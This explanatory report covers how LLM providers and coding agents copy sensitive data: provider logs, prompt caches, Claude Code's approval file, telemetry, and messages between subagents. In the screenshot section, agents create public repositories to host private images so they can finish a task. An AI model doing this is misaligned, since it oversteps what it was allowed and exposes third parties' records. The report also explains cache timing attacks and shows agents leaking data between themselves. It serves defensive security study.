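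Because of the exception for flagged content, the sessions with the most sensitive contents could be among the most likely to stay on a provider's servers for years. For example, a security engineer's session may contain attack code, which automated abuse filters look for, and may well contain working credentials too.

### What zero data retention covers

According to Lightcap, OpenAI promises that inputs and outputs under zero data retention are "never logged" and that it does not keep them as application state, which is stored data that lets a later request continue from an earlier one. This promise mattered when a judge's preservation order suspended ordinary users' right to delete their chats, because OpenAI had no logs of zero-retention traffic to preserve.

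The promise covers only particular services, though, and a customer can use a feature outside it without noticing. Some features have to store data, as Fireworks' batch files illustrated. OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation likewise listed uploaded files and batch jobs as stored until the customer deleted them. Safety checks were another exception. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI kept for human review any images that its filter flagged as possibly showing child sexual abuse. Anthropic kept the results of its automated safety checks. Caches may have separate retention rules.

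The agreement also binds only the company that signed it, so it does not cover a search service that receives the same text or a supplier that routes requests between models.

Customers can check some of this by reading the contract, confirming that the setting is active on the right account and listing the features their software uses. They can also ask the API to continue from an earlier response. If it cannot, the provider has probably not stored that response as application state, but the test does not cover logs kept for abuse monitoring or debugging. An outside auditor can examine more, but usually tests procedures rather than confirming that a particular prompt has been deleted. Notion learned only after the theft that Fireworks had retained its chats.

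The copyright case gives some idea of how hard it is to find out what a provider has kept. By July 2026 the News Plaintiffs counted at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their attempt to learn what OpenAI could search and hand over, and they had twice questioned the company's designated witness under oath. They still dispute what OpenAI kept, even after using legal powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have.

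### Privilege and the Heppner ruling

Disclosing data to a provider can also have immediate legal consequences. The clearest example so far is *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in the same New York court. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner used the consumer version of Claude to work on his defence. The FBI later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

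Heppner had typed in information he had learned from his lawyers and asked for reports on defence strategy and possible arguments. According to Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY rules that AI-generated documents are not privileged*, he then shared the reports with the lawyers, who had not suggested that he create them. He claimed protection under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence, and the work product doctrine, which shields material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

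Judge Jed S. Rakoff rejected both claims from the bench on 10 February 2026 and explained his reasons in writing a week later. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) reports that he found the exchanges with Claude were not confidential, so attorney-client privilege did not apply, and that Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction, so the documents were not work product.

The FBI found the documents when it searched Heppner's house, and would have found them there even if Anthropic had erased its own copies within the hour. By Judge Rakoff's reasoning, erasing every copy afterwards would not have made the original exchange confidential.

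Using AI does not always forfeit privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that Rakoff applied traditional principles that do not depend on the technology. Heppner used a consumer product on his own initiative. A lawyer who directs the work and uses a service with strict confidentiality terms would have a better argument on both points, although the ruling does not guarantee success.

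A court reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists as a companion ruling that protected AI-assisted material. Both decisions come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. Showing a privileged communication to an outsider usually destroys the privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or becomes likely to. A lawyer's memo that an agent sends to a provider might therefore lose its privilege but still be protected as work product.

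Agents raise a harder question than Heppner's case did, because Heppner chose what to type. An agent told to tidy a folder may open a lawyer's letter the user had forgotten. Courts tend to be more lenient about accidental disclosure if the owner took reasonable care, but an opponent could argue that giving an agent access to the whole disk was careless. United States law similarly protects trade secrets only while the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. Sending a formula to a provider under a confidentiality agreement is usually compatible with that requirement. But if an employee's agent sends it through a personal account, a competitor can cite the lapse in court even after the provider has deleted the text.

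## The audit that found prompt caches shared between customers

Besides its logs, a provider usually has a prompt cache, which holds a shorter-lived copy of what an agent has read. In the autumn of 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that run language models and found that seven let different customers share a cache (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). By timing the replies, one customer could sometimes tell that another had recently sent the same text.

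### What the cache stores

For each token of a prompt, a model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then combines the values using those weights. In the models behind agents, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same thousand tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so the provider can compute them once and reuse them.

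The match must be exact from the first token. If the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps", a prompt that starts "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the first four words, but one that starts "A quick brown fox jumps" cannot reuse any of them.

Agents depend on caching because they resend a long context that changes only at the end. OpenAI describes an example agent that took more than 90% of its input tokens from the cache. OpenAI usually charges 1.25 times the ordinary rate to write text to the cache and 0.1 times to read it back. In the 40-request session, the configuration file would cost 1.25 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.65 times the price of sending it once uncached, provided the cached copy never expired between requests. Without a cache it would cost 35 times that price, so few developers will want to turn caching off.

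OpenAI points out that the cache stores these numbers and not the text, but this gives limited protection. The model can answer a new question about a cached file without processing the file again, so the numbers must encode the file's contents, including the password. An intruder who copied them and could run the same model might well recover the text, though this would be much harder than searching a log.

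### The statistical test

Reusing cached work shortens the delay before the first token of the reply, which a customer can measure. When Gu and colleagues sent one prompt repeatedly to an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for search, most replies took around 0.09 seconds, but the few that used the cache took about 0.035 seconds.

A single fast reply proves little, because network delays and server load vary. The researchers therefore compared many replies:

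1. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between one and 25 times.
2. A second account, the "attacker", sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply.
3. They also timed replies to fresh random prompts, which could not be in any cache.
4. They repeated this in random order until they had 250 timings of each kind.

The null hypothesis was that the provider stored nothing about the victim's prompt that affected the speed of the attacker's. If so, the two sets of timings come from the same distribution:

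H₀: D(hit) = D(miss).

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if H₀ is true. Gu and colleagues rejected H₀ only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸, or below a stricter limit when they ran several tests. They first used one account in both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, then accounts in different organisations.

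The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The p-value for Perplexity was about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁴. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected the text-embedding model. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies had documented.

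Eight is a minimum, because a cache may not measurably change response times. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens read from its cache, yet the researchers found no difference in timing.

The auditors told the affected companies in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five companies made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its text-conversion model. Outsiders can rarely check what a provider does with their data, as the copyright case showed, but the auditors could here, and even their largest tests cost less than nine dollars each.

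### Why a random key is hard to guess

An observer who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody using the same cache recently sent a prompt that began with the same text. The observer must already have that text, and the reply doesn't identify the sender. A competitor might still use this to confirm that a leaked set of instructions is genuine or that somebody's agent is working on a particular document. If only a few customers share the cache, the observer may also be able to guess who sent the prompt.

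If the database password in the configuration file consists of 32 random hexadecimal characters, there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible passwords. The observer would also have to reproduce everything before the password in the context, including the developer's question and the test output, and finish before the cached copy expired. OpenAI's newer models and Anthropic's check for matches only at set points, such as the end of a message or a tool result, so a guess with half the password right looks the same as one that is entirely wrong.

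Predictable text is much easier to confirm. If a clinic's agent fills in a standard letter with one of 50 diagnoses, an observer who knows the rest of the prompt can find the right one in at most 50 guesses. A leaked diagnosis can't be changed the way a leaked password can.

A password is safe partly because a wrong guess doesn't reveal which parts were right. With n positions and k candidates for each, an observer who learns only whether the whole guess is right may need kⁿ attempts, while one who can check each position separately needs at most n × k. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this difference with test data on one commercial service, which reported exactly how many tokens it had taken from the cache. They recovered a hidden sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known options. There were 65,536 possible sequences, but the search took only 32 checks,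 or 258 requests including controls. They calculate that with 2,048 options per word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests, which a provider could notice or block.

Most services give less precise feedback. In one of the team's simulations, rounding the reported count to blocks of eight tokens cut the number of identifiable positions from 192 to 16 or 17. Gu and colleagues had tried to extract text one token at a time in 2024 and failed. They could not reliably detect a single extra token, and each guess they sent was itself cached, so a later fast reply might have reflected their own earlier guess.

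Laboratory attacks have done better. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits Song and colleagues with the first timing attack on this kind of shared cache, carried out in 2024 against vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Gu and colleagues considered that attack unlikely to work in practice. It ran without network delays, relied on knowing the likely prompts, and took more than 200 measurements per token, with the cache cleared in between.

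### Relays that share one account

Providers mostly separate customers by account, but some customers reach them through a relay, a company that forwards requests to many providers. The relay often sends everyone's requests through its own account, so the provider sees them as a single customer.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested for cache sharing between accounts in late 2025 at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, both directly and through OpenRouter, a large relay. Accounts that connected directly did not share a cache at any of the three providers, which suggests that Fireworks had fixed the problem Gu and colleagues found. Accounts that connected through OpenRouter shared caches at all three. At Groq, every test prompt from one account produced a cache hit for another, while at OpenAI only 4.8% did. The sharing disappeared when each user supplied their own key for the provider.

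Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond to the invitation he then sent.

In the summer of 2026, Sun and colleagues still found prompt caches shared between customers on OpenRouter. They detected sharing on at least one route for 12 of the 28 popular models they listed. Those 12 accounted for 33.7% of the text sent to the listed models, but a model can have several routes, so this doesn't mean that a third of requests were exposed. Of the other 16 models, one kept customers separate on the route they tested, 11 gave unclear results and four went untested.

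The team also examined five open-source programs for running a relay, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. A relay cannot easily create an account for every customer. Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces, the smallest unit with its own cache, so a relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation must make some of them share a cache. Agents are especially exposed to this kind of probing because their requests start with long, fixed instructions, which are often public. The team collected 17 sets of public instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and another coding agent, and all of them exceeded 1,024 tokens, a common minimum for caching.

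*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving every customer a separate cache prevents the leak but loses the savings on shared instructions. In Sun and colleagues' model, full separation raised input costs to between 2.29 and 3.14 times those of a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added 1.7% to 2.5%. Other recent designs, such as SafeKV, try to detect sensitive text and share the rest, so they protect only the text they detect.

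Slowing down replies to cached prompts hides the timing difference, but many providers also report the number of cached tokens and charge less for them, so an observer can still tell from the bill whether a prompt was cached.

### The providers' current rules

The main providers now document who can share a cache and how long it lasts. The table combines OpenAI's rules with those in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and DeepSeek's *Context Caching*. DeepSeek's isolation rule comes from the 2024 audit.

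| Provider | Who can share a cache | Lifetime | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation | At least 30 minutes by default on newer models, at most 24 hours | May use encrypted storage on the machine that runs the model |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace, or one organisation on some cloud platforms | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then prompt deletion | Memory only |
| Google | Users in one project | At most 24 hours for automatic caches | Memory, plus encrypted long-term storage for some newer models |
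| DeepSeek | One user | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use | Disk |

A cached copy can outlast its short stated lifetime because each use renews it. If an agent sends a request every minute, Anthropic's five-minute copy lasts for the whole session and at least five minutes afterward.

Customers have some control over caching. Google lets an administrator turn off caching for a project, or turn off only the long-term storage. On OpenAI's newer models, a developer can choose a mode that writes to the cache only if the request marks a point for it, but nobody outside the company can clear an existing entry. Google also lets developers create caches by hand, and there is no maximum lifetime for these in its caching guide. In the same guide, Google advises developers whose agents serve several people to keep a separate cache for each user's session, so that an agent cannot reuse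 one person's cached credentials for another.

Zero data retention can still allow caching. Anthropic permits both, except for certain models that have their own retention requirements. OpenAI may still store encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours under its version. Google leaves caching on by default and lists it among the settings that customers must address to achieve zero retention.

### The cache's share of the exposure

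For a developer who connects directly to one of these providers, the cache is probably a small part of the total exposure. OpenAI keeps the cached copy for at most a day, but it keeps ordinary API logs for up to 30 days and Agents API sessions until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's default cache can expire five minutes after the last request.

An intruder can also read the password directly in a log, whereas a shared cache only lets an outsider test guesses. The published accounts of the thefts from Cursor and Notion describe stored traces and chats, and none of the cache studies reports a theft of a real customer's data. But cache probing would be hard to detect because it consists of ordinary requests, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

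The risk is greater for people who use a relay's shared account, particularly if their agents handle confidential but predictable documents. They can avoid most of it by supplying their own provider key, although the relay still receives the full text of every request and may keep its own logs.

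## Claude Code's approval files and other copies on the user's side

Agents also leave copies on the user's computer, where no provider's retention terms apply. These should be the easiest copies to delete, but many are in files the user has never opened, and ordinary developer tools can publish those files. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 2,539 secrets in such files in public code repositories. Most came from the file where Claude Code records the commands its user has approved.

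### How an approval becomes a stored password

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked, switch to an automatic mode, or refuse (Blanco, 2026, *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*). The second option, "Yes, and don't ask again", adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file in the project folder.

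Some of these rules are patterns, such as `npm test *`, which permits any command that starts with `npm test`. Others contain one exact command, which Claude Code saves in full as plain text, including any password in it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

In the example of the misspelt server name, the agent might want to check that the database answers once it has corrected the spelling. It could propose this command, using the password it read earlier:

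`PGPASSWORD=Tk4-example psql -h db.example.com -c "select 1"`

The developer expects more checks of this kind and chooses not to be asked again. The password has now passed from the configuration file into the context, then into a command the model wrote, and then into a second file on disk, without the developer ever typing it. Cornelißen (2026) describes this route in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*. The Hacker News describes developers typing secrets into commands themselves, but the saved rule looks the same in both cases.

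Rotating the password alone doesn't stop the problem from recurring. An exact rule matches only the identical command, so Claude Code asks again after the password changes, and approving the new command saves the new password. Cornelißen recommends replacing the password in the command with an environment variable, a named value that the shell fills in when the command runs, so that the saved rule contains only the name.

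Another copy of the password can add risk even on a disk that already holds it, because developers may publish the copy by accident. They know that configuration files contain secrets and usually keep those files out of whatever they publish, but few expect a list of permissions to contain any.

### How the file gets published

Most software projects use git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. Each recorded version is called a commit. The folder and its history together are called a repository, which developers often share on GitHub. Git skips any file on an ignore list.

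Claude Code tries to keep the approval file private by adding it to an ignore list the first time it writes the file inside a repository. However, it uses the user's global list, which applies to one computer, and leaves the project's own list unchanged. Cornelißen describes three situations in which this fails:

- The folder becomes a git repository only later.
- Somebody copies the project to another computer, which lacks the global entry.
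- The repository already contains the file, so git disregards the ignore list and includes every new approval in later commits.

Agents can make the commits too. Claude Code's instructions for committing warn the model about two files that often contain secrets, `.env` and `credentials.json`, but do not mention Claude Code's own settings file.

Security experts have also overlooked the risk. In February 2026, a security professional at ironPeak described committing an approval file that contained database passwords and API keys. A month earlier, the security company UpGuard had studied the permissions in 18,470 public configuration files for Claude and said that such files do not contain credentials. At the rate Apiiro later found, about 200 of those files would have contained credentials.

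### Apiiro's search of public GitHub

Apiiro researchers Shmulik Cohen and Matan Giladi searched GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of their results.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files examined | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the approval file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
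| Older versions of that file in git history | Not given | 734 more, in 509 repositories |
| The settings file that teams share on purpose | 76,011 | Secrets in 298 files |
| Total, including agent transcripts | Not given | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

The researchers counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format (636 cases) or was a password or token next to the address of a public server (743 cases). An AI reviewer also had to agree that each value was a secret. They did not try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. After they notified the owners, one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

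Of the 1,379 secrets in current files, 379 were database passwords and 122 were administrative keys for Supabase, a database hosting service. Either kind gives direct access to a database. One password was for the owner account of a medical-records database. Changing that password would not recover any records a stranger had already copied.

Approvals accumulate in the file as people work. Fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes contained a secret, compared with one in ten of those over 8 kilobytes. The developers who rely on the agent most are therefore the most likely to have a secret in the file. In half the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days, and 211 repository copies made by other users contained the same secrets as the originals. Deleting the file from a project leaves it in those copies and in the project's history, so Apiiro advises owners to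 rotate every credential the file has ever held before they clean up.

The overall rate, 1.1% of current files, applies only to public files. People who publish an approval file by mistake may be less careful than average, but a public hobby project may also have fewer valuable passwords than a company's private code. The study did not estimate the rate for private repositories, where a colleague or contractor could read the same kind of file. Apiiro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but others can repeat its search of public files.

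Claude Code may be unusual in this default behaviour. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and confirmed it only in Claude Code. It occurred with the recent models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which is expected because the harness rather than the model writes the file.

### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes his comment. He acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands and wrote that his team was looking for ways to prevent the problem, possibly with a basic secret scan, but he gave no date. Users had reported the behaviour since August 2025. A bot closed the first report after 60 days without activity, and three later reports also received no reply from Anthropic.

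Cherny also argued that the public copies must have been "manually created and checked in", because Claude Code automatically puts the file on an ignore list. Apiiro's data make this doubtful as a general explanation. In about half of the repositories the researchers traced (539 of 1,105), a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Such a commit doesn't show who first added the file, and a person may have told the agent to commit everything. But the ignore list also fails in ordinary situations that involve no manual step.

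Cherny advised users to switch to auto mode, in which Claude Code decides whether most commands are safe to run. This should produce fewer saved rules, but auto mode still sometimes asks the user to approve a sensitive command. A reader pointed out that the same thing could happen then, and he replied "good catch". Auto mode does not affect the copies in the context and the transcript.

His third suggestion was to turn on secret scanning, which GitHub and similar services offer. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, but only 300 files appeared in both sets of results, and both scanners missed 215. Scanners look for known key formats, so they can miss a password that somebody made up, because it looks like any other word in a command.

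### The same file in npm packages

The approval file can also leak through npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers share packages. Publishing a package can upload everything in the project folder that the author has not excluded. Claude Code's entry in the global git ignore list has no effect on npm, so an approval file that never entered git can still be published in a package.

In the spring of 2026, the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 packages for Claude Code's approval files. It found 428, of which 33, in 30 packages, contained credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials "live", but Lakera does not say this in the sentence quoted in Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI Generated Code*.

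About one in 13 of Lakera's files contained credentials, compared with about one in 93 of Apiiro's. The two companies may have defined a credential differently, and 33 files is a small number. People who publish packages may also use more tokens in their commands, since publishing requires one.

The fix is easy once an author knows about the file. According to IT Brief UK, the researchers advise adding the `.claude` folder to npm's own ignore list and doing a dry run, which lists a package's contents without publishing it. Authors should also check versions already released, because other people may have downloaded them.

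### Transcripts and backups on disk

An approval file contains only commands, but a session transcript also contains their output. In the 40-request example, Claude Code's local transcript would contain the entire configuration file. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude Code kept these transcripts for 30 days by default, and users could change that period.

Any program that runs under the user's account can normally read these files. The blog Rentier Digital describes one developer who had 1.1 gigabytes of Claude Code transcripts in his home folder, which a malicious software package could search. His example shows a risk and does not report a theft. But the intruder in the Cursor case found working credentials in stored traces, and a thief on the developer's machine would not need to break into a company first.

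Transcripts can also become public. Subtracting the approval files and their history from Apiiro's total leaves 426 secrets, which came from shared settings, transcripts and similar files. Some tools keep conversation records in the project folder, and Cornelißen advises teams to assume that any such folder may contain secrets.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the five most recent timestamped backups of its configuration files to protect users from losing data. A developer who removes a password from a configuration file may therefore still have it in a backup, so clean-up has to include the backups too.

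### Debug output from agent skills

A secret can enter the context even if the agent never opens the file that contains it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, the study of add-on packages mentioned earlier, used automated code analysis, test runs and manual inspection. It found 1,708 flaws that could leak credentials across 520 skills, about 3% of its sample. Debug logging caused nearly three quarters of the flaws.

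Suppose a skill lets an agent add events to an online calendar:

1. The user stores the calendar's API key in an environment variable, so that the model does not have to see it.
2. The agent runs the skill's script, which loads the key and contacts the calendar service.
3. The script's author once had trouble with a connection and left in a line that prints the full request, including the key.
4. The harness captures everything the script prints and returns it to the model as the tool's result.
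5. The harness sends the key to the provider with the next request and, unless it trims the context, with every later one.

The user did what security guides recommend, and the agent did nothing unusual. A rule that stops the agent from reading a secrets file might not help, because the script loads the key itself. The script's author can remove the line that prints the key, or print only whether a key is present. Writing the debug output to a log file is less reliable, since an agent investigating a failed script is likely to open the log.

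The study counted flaws in code, not disclosed keys. A line that prints a key discloses it only if the line runs while a real key is loaded, and some of these lines run only after an error. But errors are common in agent sessions, and a script that fails repeatedly may print the same key each time.

### What telemetry records

Companies that run agents collect telemetry to learn what the agents cost and where they fail. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, as a record called a span.

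As of late 2025, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI made it optional to record instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, and included a warning that this content might be sensitive. By default, a span for a model call included details such as the model's name, the number of tokens, the duration and any error type. In several of OpenTelemetry's Python libraries, a developer could turn on message capture with one environment variable.

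When capture is on, a tracing tool may record the full input of every model call. In the 40-request session, the password would appear in 35 spans, one for each request from 6 to 40, and again in the span for the tool call that read the file. Developers tend to turn on capture to find out why an agent is misbehaving, and the agent may well be reading configuration files and error logs then.

Claude Code does not export this kind of telemetry until somebody switches it on. Anthropic's example settings file switches it on with one line and sets the export format with another. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its staff. These can contain the same lines, so an individual developer may not have made the choice. By default, the exported events have included the length of a prompt but not its text. Further switches add prompts and details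 of tool calls, which can include a shell command containing a password.

Other tools have had less cautious defaults. In 2025 OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, had tracing on by default and sent the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls to OpenAI's dashboard unless the developer turned this off. OpenAI did not offer this tracing to customers with zero data retention. Developers had to turn on LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, but it then recorded inputs and outputs unless they hid them.

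Telemetry goes to an address that the developer or employer configures. This often belongs to an outside monitoring company, which has its own retention period even if the model provider stores nothing. Inside the organisation, many more people may be able to search the monitoring system than are allowed to know the database password. The organisation can filter the records before exporting them, but a filter that looks for known key formats has the same weakness as the scanners in Apiiro's test.

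### Screenshots in public repositories

The copies described so far are by-products of an agent's work. In a 2026 case, agents deliberately published internal material to finish the task. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images, from developers at over 300 organisations, that agents had posted to public GitHub repositories. It published its report, *PixelLeak*, on 29 September.

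The developers had asked an agent to make a routine change to a program's appearance and attach before-and-after screenshots to a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review. A person can drag an image into GitHub's web page. But GitHub's command-line program, which agents use, could not attach images, as Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Many agents got round this by putting the images in a public repository and linking to them from the private pull request.

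Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, using a version of Minesweeper as the private project. In its written reasoning, the model noted that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in the pull request's description and that the project was supposed to contain only one file. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". In the reasoning Glow quotes, the model considered whether reviewers could see the images but not who else could.

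Around a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent had found the tool by itself. At one software vendor, public posting began as one agent's workaround and became a standard procedure before anyone reviewed it. More than a dozen agents adopted it as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

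Companies had little chance of noticing the images. In 93% of cases they were in a repository under an employee's personal username, so a check of the company's own GitHub account would have missed them. Secret scanners usually check only text.

Glow advises affected organisations to delete the screenshots everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and rotate any credential legible in them. Rotating credentials will help with few of these screenshots. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, they contained a utility company's billing records, and at a financial firm they included a withdrawal screen for a named client. Neither the utility nor the client took part in the agent's session, and neither can replace the exposed information.

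## The AgentLeak benchmark and messages between subagents

Agents also copy what they read into the contexts of other agents. A coding agent often starts a subagent to search a large project, and the messages between the two can carry private data in both directions. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that agents sent each other private data that the task did not require in 68.8% of 4,979 test runs.

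### How a main agent delegates

The main agent writes a task message in ordinary language and calls a tool that starts the subagent. The subagent reads files and runs commands in its own context, then writes a report, which the harness adds to the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives much the same reason for using them in Codex. By March 2026, most well-known coding agents offered subagents, according to a list by the software developer Willison (2026).

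An agent can pass private data to a subagent in the task message. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that gave its user a clean appointment confirmation, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent for verification.

A subagent's report can also carry data up to the main agent. One Claude Code user, who was planning to remove a project's secrets file, told Claude that it had already read the secrets. Claude replied that its "Explore" subagent had read the file and returned the full text to the main conversation. A model's description of its own session can be wrong, but this sequence would not be unusual, because the subagent's job was to report what it found and the file was part of the project.

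### What AgentLeak measured

AgentLeak consists of 1,000 invented tasks, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task includes 29 private fields, and the agents need three of them. To schedule an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Two experts in each domain judged which fields were necessary. Any unnecessary field that appears in a channel, word for word or in paraphrase, counts as a leak.

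The researchers ran every task on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. After they excluded 21 failed runs, 4,979 pairs remained.

| Channel | Tested on | Share with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 4,979 runs | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 4,979 runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 runs | 68.8% |
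| Shared memory | 4,979 runs | 46.7% |
| Arguments sent to tools | 100 tasks per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Logs, including written reasoning | 100 tasks per model | Higher than for tool arguments (85% against 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Tool results and generated files | Demonstrations only | No rate given |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers, possibly because the coordinator received a more structured task. But it also added two channels, and the share of runs with a leak in the answer, messages or memory rose to 68.9%. Memory made almost no difference to that total, since every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the answer.

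An audit of final answers alone would have passed 2,076 runs in which the messages or memory contained a leak. These made up 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues mistakenly describe the 41.7% as the share of violations missed. Such runs were most common in healthcare, at 62.4% of healthcare runs, and least common in corporate tasks, at 24.6% of corporate runs.

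All five models leaked data more often in messages between subagents than in answers to the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages, and Mistral Large leaked most, in 47.5% and 96.2%. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 17.2% and 76.8%, so a model that leaks relatively little to its user may leak much more to another agent.

Attacks do not explain these rates. In the half of the tasks that involved no attack, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found leaks in only 28% to 35% of messages. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but its own breakdown contradicts this. The rate for a given system could therefore be far from 68.8%.

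The figures also depend on a strict definition. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat an unnecessary message between agents as a failure to minimise data, but do not claim that each case is a breach. If a clinic runs both agents on the same provider's servers, the message may reach no new company. It still creates another copy of the data, which may end up in transcripts and telemetry, and if the worker runs on a different provider's model, a second company receives the data.

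The models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones still have the problem. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate ordinary applications, and 12 of them disclosed inappropriate information in more than half the scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so everyday rates are probably lower.

Filters on the final answer don't stop leaks through other channels. In a separate AgentLeak test, one such filter cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. The researchers then built a filter for messages and memory and tested it on 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the task completion rate also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some worker agents needed data the filter removed.

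### Larger teams of agents

AgentLeak used only two agents at a time. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of its tasks with teams of up to ten. The share of tasks with a leak hardly changed, at 60.6% to 62.8%, but the data reached more recipients. In the larger teams, private data reached at least one added agent that was not authorised to have it in 34.4% to 52.2% of tasks. A hierarchy of seven agents had the highest rate. The rate was no higher with ten agents that could all talk to each other than with four.

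Leak rates depended heavily on the software that connects the agents. With the same model and tasks, they ranged from 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% in AutoGen, a framework in which agents exchange messages. Rates also differed between models, with GPT-5-mini disclosing data to added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of tasks, compared with 9.3% to 11.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Private data spread further through shared records than through messages. In AutoGen, an agent learns a detail only if the previous agent repeats it in a message. Added agents received the private data in 34.0% of runs when one of them was in direct contact with the agent that first had it, but in only 2.8% when the data had to pass through an intermediary. In LangGraph, where later agents can read a shared record, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that other differences between the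 frameworks may contribute to the gap.

Gemini 3.7 Flash forwarded identifiers such as phone or account numbers in 0% to 3.7% of cases, but it forwarded internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. A filter that matches number formats would miss most of what this model forwarded.

### Shared memory and automatic summaries

Some teams of agents share a memory that each agent can search. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested one such system with 164 searches by agents that were not permitted to see the entry in question. Of these searches, 43.9% returned entries outside the agent's permitted scope. An agent can therefore receive private data that no other agent chose to send it.

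Data can also persist in automatic summaries. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction cuts a context's token count by 90% to 99%. The model selects what to keep, and its selection may differ between runs, so a user cannot assume that a password has been either removed or kept.

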